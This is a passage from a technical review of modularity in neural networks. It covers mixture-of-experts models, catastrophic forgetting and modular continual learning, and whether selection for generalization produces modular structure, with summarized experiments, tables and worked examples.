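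Experiments gave similar results. The size of the phone book a model could memorize depended on its total parameters, and a mixture of experts with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. When models had to find the shortest path in new networks of 50 points, active parameters predicted performance better than total parameters, and adding experts helped little.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Mixtures matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on questions about facts but did worse on common sense and mathematics. This comparison puts mixtures at a disadvantage because they use much less computation for each token. Earlier studies that compared models using equal computation had consistently found that mixtures did better overall.

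So a mixture is often the better choice at equal computation, but that is a gain in efficiency. To see whether dividing a model into experts also changes what it learns, Jelassi and colleagues compared models that predicted held-out text equally well. The mixtures scored higher than the dense models on factual knowledge and about the same on reasoning. In mathematics, all but the smallest mixtures also had a larger gap between their scores on training problems and on new ones than dense models with the same total number of parameters, which suggests more memorization. These tests used new problems but didn't withhold particular combinations of skills, so they give no sign that mixtures handle new combinations better but can't rule it out.

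Nakamura and colleagues varied the number of experts and the number active at once while keeping training computation fixed. Among models with the same training error, those that used more computation per token did better at reasoning. Memory kept improving as total parameters increased, but reasoning was best at a particular ratio of training data to parameters, so having too many experts for the available data can hurt reasoning. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering changed these trends.

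## Learning tasks in sequence without forgetting earlier ones

Most of the networks described so far learned all their tasks at once. A network that learns tasks one after another may forget the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Even a network with a single weight $w$, which outputs $wx$ for the input $x$, can forget an earlier task. Suppose task A requires the output $2x$ and task B requires $-x$. Training on A brings $w$ to 2. Training on B then brings it to −1, which raises the squared error on A from 0 to $9x^2$. The examples of B contain no information about A, so the training error doesn't reflect this increase.

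There are two common remedies that keep a single network. Replay mixes stored examples of A into the training on B. Regularization discourages changes to the weights that matter for A. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds this penalty to the error on B:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^A)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^A$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A, $F_i$ estimates how much A depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. With only one weight, both remedies can at best find a compromise between the tasks. For example, replaying A and B equally gives $w = 0.5$ and an error of $2.25x^2$ on each task. A larger network has other weights that can be adjusted for the new task.

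Separate modules remove the conflict because one can keep $w_A = 2$ while the other learns $w_B = -1$, as long as something selects the right module for each input. But separation also prevents what is learned on one task from helping with the other. If B instead required $2.1x$, the shared weight would start at 2, with an error of $0.01x^2$, while a new module starting at 0 would have an error of $4.41x^2$. Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* that complete separation may eliminate this transfer along with the interference.

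### Evolving networks for two seasons

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) tested whether modular networks forget less. Their simulated organisms had to learn which foods to eat. Each organism met four foods in summer and four others in winter, and in each season two were nutritious and two were poisonous. A season lasted five days and a lifetime lasted three years, so an organism that remembered last summer's foods had an advantage when summer returned. The poisonous foods changed from one lifetime to the next, so organisms could not inherit knowledge of which foods to avoid.

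Each organism's network had eight inputs for the foods, two for reward and punishment, 16 hidden neurons and one output that decided whether to eat. During a lifetime, its weights changed according to

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, m_i\, a_i\, a_j$$

where $a_j$ and $a_i$ are the activities of the neurons at the two ends of a connection and $\eta$ is a fixed learning rate. The signal $m_i$ comes from special modulatory neurons. When it is 0, the connection stays as it is, so a network can learn in one place while leaving another unchanged.

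Ellefsen and colleagues evolved the wiring of neural networks in simulation over 20,000 generations, with 400 networks in each. One version of the simulation favoured networks that performed well, while the other also favoured those with fewer connections, a preference that earlier work had found to produce modular wiring. They ran each version 100 times and examined the best network from each run.

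| | No connection cost | Connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
| Median modularity score, $Q$ | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Networks with reward and punishment inputs in a separate module | 4% | 31% |
| Median performance (0.5 for eating everything, 1 for a perfect record) | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Median performance when learned weights were reset after every season | 0.91 | 0.91 |

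The last row is the best evidence that forgetting explains the difference in performance. Resetting the learned weights erased what the networks had learned, and the advantage of the connection cost disappeared. The reset improved the networks without a connection cost, so what they had learned in one season had been interfering with their performance in the next. It made the networks with a connection cost worse, so they had been benefiting from what they had learned earlier.

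Ellefsen and colleagues also counted how often the 50 best networks of each version knew all four foods of a season, and how often they still knew them a season later. The networks with a connection cost learned more and retained more. They forgot a season's foods not significantly more or less often than the other networks, but they forgot a smaller share of what they had learned.

It is less clear that modularity was the cause. The two groups differed by only 0.05 in $Q$, while one had less than half as many connections as the other. Performance correlated with both modularity and sparsity, and Ellefsen and colleagues say they can't rule out a direct effect of sparsity. The modules also didn't divide the work as in the single-weight example. Where a separate module appeared, it handled reward and punishment, and *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple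 neural networks* notes that different modules for different tasks did not emerge. Modular wiring was also not enough by itself. Without modulatory neurons, the networks with a connection cost had a higher $Q$, 0.33, but scored only 0.72.

The result held with more seasons and more foods, though the advantage shrank when seasons were longer. The networks could have at most 150 connections, and every food had its own input, so information about summer and winter was already separate when it entered the network. Ellefsen and colleagues leave open what happens when skills share inputs or networks are larger. Their method would also be hard to scale up, since each run produced about eight million networks.

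### Protected weights that later tasks did not reuse

The summer and winter foods had little in common, so there was not much to transfer. Csordás and colleagues tested tasks that had much in common, using a sequence of 11 tasks on handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels of every image in its own fixed order. A new first layer can undo the scrambling, so a network that has learned one task could reuse all its later layers for the next.

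They trained the weights together with on/off masks that selected the weights each task needed. After each task, they froze those weights and reset the unused ones. They also gave every task a new first layer, so that earlier tasks could not use up the weights needed to unscramble the pixels. This made transfer as easy as possible, but new tasks still shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones until the unused weights ran out. That happened first in the small output layer.

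When the masks for a new task started out with an 88% chance of keeping each old weight and a 27% chance of using each new one, the tasks shared considerably more weights in the later layers. But the researchers knew in advance that the tasks should share those layers, which a designer usually doesn't know.

Protecting old weights therefore does not lead a network to build on them. The duplication also takes up space. If 11 tasks each needed the same number of weights, and each task after the first shared 20% of its weights with earlier ones, together they would occupy nine times as many weights as a single task. The experiment measured shared weights, not accuracy or learning speed, so it doesn't show how much the missing transfer would affect either.

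### Adding modules as tasks arrive

Another approach is to add modules during training and let later tasks use earlier modules. *MoRe* (2026) describes several such designs. Progressive networks add a new column of layers for each task and connect it to all the previous columns. This protects old tasks and allows transfer, but 100 tasks would require 100 columns and connections between 4,950 pairs. Other designs keep a library of smaller modules and decide for each task which to reuse and which to add. These designs were in the minority for a long time, and *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) found that the vast majority of work on learning tasks in sequence had not learned explicitly compositional structures.

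In *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures*, Mendez and Eaton (2020) trained the network on each task in two stages. They kept the modules fixed while the network learned how to combine them, and adjusted the modules only occasionally. They did this because a network starting a new task hasn't yet learned how to combine its modules, so large errors could lead to harmful changes in modules that work well. In one version, they also tried adding one module per task and kept it if it reduced validation error.

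The table shows average accuracy after 20 tasks, each of which was to tell apart five classes of CIFAR-100 photographs.

| Network | Replay | EWC | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all tasks | 51.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% |
| Modules and combinations trained together | 65.8% | 42.9% | 43.9% |
| Two stages, fixed number of modules | 58.7% | 48.0% | 54.8% |
| Two stages, modules added when useful | 77.6% | 77.6% | 73.0% |

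The design in the last row did well even without replay or EWC, so most of its protection against forgetting came from the two stages and the added modules. With a fixed number of modules, training in two stages did worse than joint training when both used replay, presumably because four initial tasks had not produced enough suitable modules. Adding modules made little difference on digits and clothing. Freezing all old modules and only adding new ones gave 78.4% on the photographs, slightly better than any result in the table. It also did best on the digits and clothing, but it needed far more modules.

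Modules helped most when the tasks were very different. In a sequence of 40 tasks that mixed digits, clothing and birds, a single network with replay was 7.1% accurate on the bird tasks, where guessing would give 10%. The two-stage network with added modules was 74.2% accurate. When tasks were nearly alike, a single model could be better. For predicting exam scores at 139 London schools, one linear model with replay had an error of 10.34, compared with 10.65 for a combination of models.

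### Choosing modules without a task label

Mendez and Eaton learned a separate combination of modules for each task, so their system has to be told which task an input belongs to. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that can work without being told the task at test time. Each module has a second part that is trained to reconstruct the module's input from its output. A small reconstruction error means the input resembles what the module trained on, so the module gets a larger weight in the layer's output. If an input is unusual for every module in a layer, the network adds a new module and keeps the old ones frozen.

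A new module could produce outputs in a format that the later modules can't use, and a similar mismatch probably caused the chain networks to fail on SQOOP. Ostapenko and colleagues therefore first train the new module to produce outputs that resemble the inputs the later modules have already learned to process.

The method was tested on five sequences of five or six image-classification tasks each. The table gives averages over the five sequences. MNTDP is an earlier system that searches its library for a good set of modules for each task and needs the task label to retrieve that set.

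| Method | Average accuracy | Average number of modules |
|---|---|---|
| One wide network without protection | 45.2% | Equivalent to about 23 |
| EWC | 57.8% | Equivalent to about 23 |
| Replay | 61.7% | 4, plus stored images |
| Separate network for each task | 63.2% | 23.2 |
| MNTDP | 65.3% | 16.6 |
| Local module composition, task label for the last layer only | 64.9% | 18.1 |
| Local module composition, no task label | 63.3% | 18.4 |

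The modular systems that had task labels were more accurate than separate networks and used 22% to 28% fewer modules, so they transferred something between tasks. They beat replay by only three to four percentage points, and they did worse than replay on one sequence, in which the last task repeated the first with about ten times as much data. On that sequence, a version of replay that treated the repeated classes as the same reached 65.3% accuracy, while no modular system exceeded 62.6%. Replay could use the new data to improve on the old task, but the frozen modules could not be updated.

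After a longer sequence of 100 tasks, MNTDP had 142 modules and 68.9% accuracy, while local module composition had 32 modules and 63.9%. A separate four-module network for each task would have required 400 modules. Local module composition has to choose modules from the input alone, and its accuracy was lower, at about 61%, when it had 98 modules. This suggests that a larger library makes the right modules harder to select.

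Ostapenko and colleagues also tested new combinations. They trained networks in sequence on five pairs of digits, each in a different combination of foreground and background colours, then tested them on all 25 pairings of digits and colours. EWC and MNTDP both prevented forgetting, but local module composition did significantly better on the new pairings. For example, MNTDP was 24% less accurate on the digits 0 and 1 with their two colours swapped. MNTDP retrieves a stored set of modules by task label, so it can't form a new set for an unfamiliar pairing. Local module composition also did poorly without the training step that matches a new module's outputs to later modules. A modular network can therefore remember old tasks without being able to recombine their parts.

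These comparisons used small networks, and newer results suggest that the right baseline depends on the network. *Layers Matter* (2026) compared replay with EWC on a sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks. Replay was better on ResNets, a standard family of deep image networks, whether it stored 500, 2,000 or 6,200 examples. On a small convolutional network, every version of EWC was better than replay, and EWC combined with just 500 stored examples beat replay alone at all three storage sizes. The paper did not test a modular network, but a modular method that beats EWC on a deep network might still lose to replay. Replay requires keeping old data, however, which privacy rules may forbid.

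### Two training regimes

Modules can reduce forgetting only if a single network would otherwise forget. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found that whether a single network forgets depends on how it learns. Their networks learned task A, then task B, and then returned to A. In each task, six plants each had a summer and a winter position on a dial, and the angle between the two positions was the same for every plant. Task B used new plants, and its angle was the same as in A, slightly different or very different.

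Korte and colleagues compared a network of 50 recurrent neurons with one made of two unconnected modules of 25, one for each task. They trained about 3,050 networks in all and varied the size of the initial weights by a factor of 2,000.

With large initial weights, a network can learn mostly by adjusting its output layer, and its hidden activity stays close to where it started. In this "lazy" regime, the hidden activity is high-dimensional, meaning that it varies in many independent directions. With small initial weights, the network has to build its hidden activity during training. The activity in this "rich" regime is low-dimensional, made up of a few patterns that suit the task.

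Both kinds of network learned both tasks well in either regime. In the lazy regime, the two networks had about the same accuracy on task A after learning task B. In the rich regime, the single network's accuracy on A dropped after it learned B, especially when the two angles were very different, while the modular network still performed well on A.

The output layer shows why the regime could matter. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the hidden activities for an example of each task, one training step on B changes the output for A by

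$$\Delta y_A = -\eta\, e_B\,(h_B \cdot h_A)$$

where $e_B$ is the output error on B and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The change is proportional to the overlap between the two activities. Two random patterns across 50 neurons typically have an overlap of about 14% of the maximum, whereas patterns confined to a few shared directions can overlap almost completely. A large overlap is harmful if the tasks need different outputs, but it can help if they need similar ones.

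In the modular network, the inactive module receives only zeros and so produces only zeros. The overlap is therefore zero in both regimes, and learning B can affect A only through four shared constants in the output layer. This design almost guarantees that the modular network will remember A, so the experiment mainly shows when a single network forgets. Size does not explain the modular network's advantage, since it had 1,850 recurrent parameters and the single network had 3,100. The advantage was smaller when both modules received all the inputs, so sending each task to its own module accounted for an important part of the benefit.

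Korte and colleagues also report that the modular network's activity for the two tasks overlapped more when the angles were similar. This is hard to reconcile with the design they describe, in which the tasks use different neurons and their activity should not overlap.

A large network that keeps learning new features could still forget earlier tasks, and might still benefit from modules. The main experiments varied dimensionality but not size, using 50 hidden neurons in both regimes. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) studied size directly and found that wider networks do better on sequences of tasks only when the extra width makes training lazier. Learning many new features helped only when the tasks were very similar. Korte and colleagues tested only two small tasks, not longer sequences or larger benchmarks.

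Lazy training protects old tasks by leaving the hidden layers mostly unchanged, but it may also prevent a network from learning parts that it can reuse. In the gated linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, large initial weights, which lead to lazy training, prevented the network from learning the shared solution that worked on new routes.

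## Whether the benefit for unseen cases can shape what training selects

Gradient descent responds only to errors on the training examples, so even if modules help with unseen cases, that benefit doesn't explain why training would produce them. Modules did help with unseen cases on SQOOP, but only when designers had arranged them in a tree.

### Two solutions with the same training error

Suppose a linear network has to copy each of two inputs to its own output, and the training inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 2). A modular solution has a separate channel for each input. A mixed solution sends the average of the inputs to both outputs:

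$$W_{\text{modular}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{mixed}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both are right on the training inputs. For the new combination (1, 2), the modular solution gives (1, 2) and the mixed one gives (1.5, 1.5), a squared error of 0.5. The gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\hat{y}_i^{(n)} - y_i^{(n)}\big)\,x_j^{(n)}$$

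The sum includes only the $N$ training examples, and every term is zero for both solutions. A network that reaches the mixed solution therefore stays there, whatever its error on (1, 2).

The starting weights determine which solution the network reaches. Because the two inputs are equal in every training example, the two weights to an output always get the same update, so the difference between them never changes. A network that starts with all weights at zero ends at the mixed solution. Weight decay also favours the mixed solution, because its squared weights add up to 1, while those of the modular solution add up to 2.

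*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* reports a similar result for nonlinear networks. The networks had separate channels for two inputs and had to reproduce a round hill whose height depended on $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. In one experiment, training points came only from the two quadrants where the inputs have the same sign. Most of the networks extended the hill correctly to the other quadrants. But in about two or three of 20 runs, the two channels' contributions added up when the signs matched and partly cancelled when they differed, which produced a ridge where the hill should have sloped away. Both solutions fit the training data, so even a correctly divided network can learn the wrong one.

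Training error rarely reaches exactly zero, and the small differences that remain on the training examples can still change the weights. But training can favor modular solutions only if something turns their benefit on unseen cases into a difference that the selection process measures, or if they happen to have another advantage during training.

| Route | What the process compares | What it selects |
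|---|---|---|
| Later tasks join the training data | Performance on each task as it arrives | Weights, or genomes in simulated evolution |
| The training objective rewards adaptation | Errors after adjusting to a task | The shared weights from which adaptation starts |
| Designers use held-out tests | Scores of finished networks | Trained networks, architectures and training methods |
| Modules have another advantage | Sensitivity to noise, cost or performance with limited capacity | Weights, for a reason other than unseen cases |

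### Goals that keep changing

In the copying example, adding (1, 2) to the training data leaves only the modular solution. The weights to the first output must then satisfy both $W_{11} + W_{12} = 1$ and $W_{11} + 2W_{12} = 1$, so $W_{12}$ must be 0. The same reasoning for the second output shows that $W_{21}$ must be 0.

Natural selection, like gradient descent, can't favour a trait for benefits that haven't occurred yet. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether changing environments could overcome this limit. Facilitated variation is the idea that the way organisms develop makes small random genetic changes unusually likely to be useful.

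Logic circuits of up to 12 gates evolved in populations of 5,000 over 100,000 generations. A typical goal was to output 1 if $x$ and $y$ differed or if $w$ and $z$ differed. The goal stayed the same in some runs, but in others it changed every 20 generations, for example by requiring $x$ and $y$ to match instead of differ.

Under changing goals, the circuits evolved one module for each pair of inputs and a third to combine the results. Circuits evolved under a fixed goal did not form these modules, even though the goal had the same parts. When the goal switched, the circuits from changing goals usually needed only one or two mutations to adapt, often within a single generation. Those from a fixed goal needed about 12 times as many generations and five times as many mutations. Under changing goals, the average effect of a mutation on other modules was also smaller, at 0.01 compared with 0.04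 under a fixed goal, while its effect on its own module was slightly larger.

Selection depended only on how well circuits met the current goal. But each time the goal switched, circuits whose descendants could adapt to the new one with a single mutation had an advantage.

Parter and colleagues also tested 20 goals in which one operation was new to the circuits. Populations that had evolved under changing goals adapted faster than those that had evolved under a fixed goal. When the researchers mixed the two in equal numbers, descendants of the changing-goal populations took over in about 70% of runs. For random goals without the shared structure, both were equally likely to take over. Switching between unrelated goals usually produced no circuit that could adapt quickly to both. In a second model, based on the folding of RNA molecules, changing goals helped with new combinations of familiar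 shapes but made no significant difference when one of the shapes was new.

The advantage disappeared within a few tens of generations once the goal stopped changing and larger circuits were penalized. The penalty was 0.2 for each gate above ten, which is considerable when a perfect circuit scores 1. The adaptable circuits usually had more gates than the current goal required, so the penalty worked against them.

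Changing goals can also produce memory without much generalization. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, simulated a network of genes that influence one another as an organism develops. The organisms were like insects with four features, such as wings and antennae, that could each be present or absent. The simulation switched the target of selection among three combinations from a family of eight.

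When the target changed every two generations, the organisms evolved a compromise that matched none of the three. When it changed only every four million generations, they evolved to produce only the first target. At intermediate rates, they could produce all three targets and, less readily, three new members of the family. They did not evolve to produce the whole family at any rate. At a moderate rate, the match to the three past targets kept improving, while the match to the whole family improved and then got worse, much as when a neural network overfits its training data.

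Kouvaris and colleagues then made connections between genes costly, so that an organism's fitness was

$$f = b - \lambda c$$

where $b$ measures the match to the current target, $c$ is the cost of the connections and $\lambda$ sets how much that cost matters. Charging for the squares of the connection strengths helped somewhat, as did adding noise to the targets. Charging for their absolute values, which pushes weak connections all the way to zero, allowed the organisms to produce the whole family. This worked with $\lambda = 0.22$, but at 0.4 the cost prevented them from learning anything.

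The simulation kept one genome at a time and accepted a mutation only if it raised fitness on the current target. Lineages never competed over how well their descendants adapted, so generalization gave no advantage. It was a side effect of selection for connections with a low penalty. Some features reliably went together across the varied targets, and the penalty removed connections that reflected accidental pairings.

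### A failed replication and the discussion around it

*Selection Theorems*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, describes one team's research into what makes learned systems modular. The project began in 2022 at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The team initially argued that modularity should speed up adaptation to a changed goal by making the search easier. If the goal changes in one respect, and one module handles that part of the goal, only that module has to change. If the module holds a tenth of the network's parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions.

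The team defined a change between two goals as modular if two networks, one good at each goal, can differ in only one module. A commenter pointed out that a network often needs only about a tenth of its parameters to compute a function, so changing only that tenth would make almost any two goals count as modularly related. A team member agreed that this was a problem.

Another commenter argued that several small parts should be easier to train than one large network. A team member replied that the optimizer receives only the error of the whole network. If one module works and another doesn't, the total error is still large, and training may change the module that already works.

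The team also tried to repeat a 2005 experiment by Kashtan and Alon, in which small evolved networks took eight pixels as input and had to recognize patterns in the left and right halves. The goal alternated between detecting a pattern on both sides and detecting one on at least one side. Kashtan and Alon had found that this alternation produced a module for each side, but the team's networks did not form separate modules whether the goal alternated or not. The team used a simpler selection method and did not repeat the logic-circuit experiments, so this failure doesn't overturn the results of Parter and colleagues, but it does suggest that the effect is less general than it appeared from the original experiment.

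The team's explanation was that repeating one switch many times selects for networks that make that particular switch easily. A tangled network may do this better than a modular one. To prevent such fine-tuning, the team proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with shared subtasks and never repeating one. The results of Kouvaris and colleagues make the fine-tuning explanation plausible, because their organisms remembered three targets much better than they generalized to the rest. The team's other explanation was that its search could not find modular solutions at all.

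One commenter doubted that the set-up should produce modules. An organism that may be born in summer or winter can evolve a sensor for the season and adjust its behaviour, but the team's networks received no signal indicating the current goal. A team member thought the two cases were nearly the same because both reward keeping the shared parts and changing one module.

The team also discussed a 2013 experiment by Clune, Mouret and Lipson on the same pattern task. The goal stayed fixed while a penalty on connections produced modules. When the goal later changed once, the modular networks adapted faster than the others. This benefit came after the modules had formed, so it could not have caused them.

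### Rewarding adaptation and choosing finished networks

Meta-learning brings unseen cases into the training objective directly. If $A_t(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the network has adapted to task $t$, the objective is

$$L_{\text{meta}}(\theta) = \sum_t L_t^{\text{new}}\big(A_t(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_t^{\text{new}}$ is the error on examples that the network did not use for adapting.

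In the copying example, suppose the network adapts to (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the objective then measures its error on (1, 2). Adaptation can't change the difference between the two weights leading to an output, so the only way to reduce the error on (1, 2) is to start with the right difference. Training therefore moves the starting weights until adaptation leads to the modular solution. The benefit on a case outside the adaptation data shapes the starting weights, but only because the designer included that case in the objective.

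An objective that rewards adaptation still covers only the kinds of task included in training. Schug and colleagues trained hypernetworks with this kind of objective, and the networks failed on new pairs of modules when the training tasks had not linked the modules. MAML, which is designed for adaptation but has no separate modules, never learned those tasks well. Rewarding adaptation therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will find reusable parts.

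Designers can also use held-out tests to choose among finished networks. This doesn't change the weights, but it can still favour decomposed solutions if training sometimes finds them, as it seems to have done in 3 of 15 MAC runs on the hardest SQOOP split. At that rate, a designer who trained five networks and kept the best would get such a solution about two-thirds of the time.

A designer can use the same tests to choose an architecture, and the choice depends on what the tests contain. Among the networks of Willems and colleagues, a designer would choose the modular one at the lowest coverage but would have little reason to prefer it at higher coverage. D'Amario and colleagues' network with eight encoders would do best on a test with swapped colours but not on one with new arrangements of modules.

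Held-out scores also have a limit that better tests can't remove. Consider a copying network with a hidden layer of two neurons, whose activities are

$$h_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The output layer can recover both inputs exactly, since $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2} = x_1$ and $(h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2} = x_2$. Both hidden neurons mix the inputs, but the network is still right on every possible input, so no test of its outputs can distinguish it from a network with separate channels.

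### Noise, cost and limited capacity

Noise inside the network can distinguish modular solutions from tangled ones. A commenter on the forum suggested that noise favours modular solutions, and Qian and colleagues later found conditions under which it does. Their explanation is that a tangled network often relies on unwanted contributions cancelling out, and noise makes the cancellation inexact.

The table shows their formula for the extra error, $\sigma^2\sum W^2|h|^{\alpha}$, applied to the two copying networks with $\sigma = 1$.

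| How the noise depends on activity | Input (1, 0): separate | Input (1, 0): mixed | Input (1, 1): separate | Input (1, 1): mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all ($\alpha = 0$) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance proportional to activity ($\alpha = 1$) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Variance proportional to its square ($\alpha = 2$) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In a linear network like this one, only the noise in the middle row makes a difference, and it favours separate channels only when one input is active at a time. Qian and colleagues got separate channels in a linear network when they combined this noise with such inputs, but their nonlinear networks did not need them. When they replaced the noise with the corresponding penalty, neurons whose responses level off at high input produced weaker modules.

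The channels followed the structure of the task. In one version, the network had to mix two of its four inputs before applying a separate function to each result. With the penalty, its first layer formed three channels, one of which mixed the two inputs, and the later layers formed four.

Another forum post, *regularization causes modularity causes generalization*, argues that penalties on weights and dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, improve generalization by making networks more modular. A commenter objected that dropout might instead lead neurons to form extra connections, in case any one of them is lost. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, switching off 5% of neurons at a time did produce modular connections, because the resulting noise grows with activity. A penalty on squared weights did not, so any help it gives with generalization must sometimes have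 another cause.

Networks trained with Qian and colleagues' penalty also tolerated noise better than networks trained with ordinary weight decay, once there were enough training examples for modules to form. But nobody tested whether these modules help with new combinations, as the hand-made ones did.

The penalty can't overcome the limits of the training data either. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples close enough together to compare. Suppose "close" means within a fifth of each input's range. With $D$ inputs, such a neighbourhood takes up $1/5^D$ of the space and must contain at least $D$ examples, so the whole space requires about $D \times 5^D$ examples, or 2,500 for four inputs and about 3.1 million for eight.

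A penalty favours modules only if it is lower for modular networks. In the one-layer copying network, separate channels need two connections instead of four, but their squared weights are larger. Kouvaris and colleagues penalized connections and got organisms that could produce the whole family, while penalizing gates in the logic circuits removed the ability to adapt. Whether simplicity favours modules also depends on how it is measured. The compact perceptron that Redhardt and colleagues proved to exist saves neurons by reusing one procedure for every combination, which doesn't require a separate group of neurons for each task module.

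Limited capacity can also favour a division of work. Béna and Goodman varied the size of their two modules and the number of connections between them. When both modules received both digits, they specialized only if each was too small to recognize both digits alone. When each module received its own digit, the number of connections affected specialization most. A strong correlation between the digits prevented specialization, since knowing one digit revealed much about the other. Specialization was stronger when the two inputs came from different sets of letters.

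Specialization also changed while a network processed a single input, and fell as soon as the modules exchanged a lot of information. When each module had its own output, one module often came to determine the final decision and learned to recognize both digits. In all these experiments, the pressure to specialize came from doing the training task with few resources, and Béna and Goodman did not test new combinations.

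Networks trained on a task with separate parts often don't form modules unless training adds a pressure to do so. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks had to hold two independent items in memory, and their neurons responded to mixtures of both unless training penalized information shared between two groups of neurons. The kind of pressure also matters. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* reports that forcing weights into clusters, unlike making groups of neurons compete, harms accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

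### When pressure to generalize could favour modules

A commenter on the regularization post argues that since modularity causes generalization, selecting for generalization selects for modularity. This doesn't follow if tangled networks can generalize as well, like the copying network with mixed hidden neurons. The argument also assumes that something selects for generalization, which ordinary training on a fixed set of examples does not do.

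The argument is more convincing when new combinations keep arriving and networks are penalized for failing on them. The combinations must share parts and vary enough that a network can't just tune itself to a few of them. Modular networks must also adapt faster, or score higher, than the non-modular ones that the search can reach. The logic circuits of Parter and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions, since the same kind of circuit became modular when its goals changed but not when they stayed fixed. However, these circuits had at most 12 gates and evolved by mutation and selection instead of gradient descent.

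Béna and Goodman consider it plausible that a need to generalize could promote modular architectures in neural networks, but they note that nobody has shown this yet. A direct test would train two groups of identical networks with the same noise and costs, and feed errors on new combinations back into training for only one group. Both groups would need equally varied training data, because more varied data can favour reusable parts even when generalization isn't rewarded.
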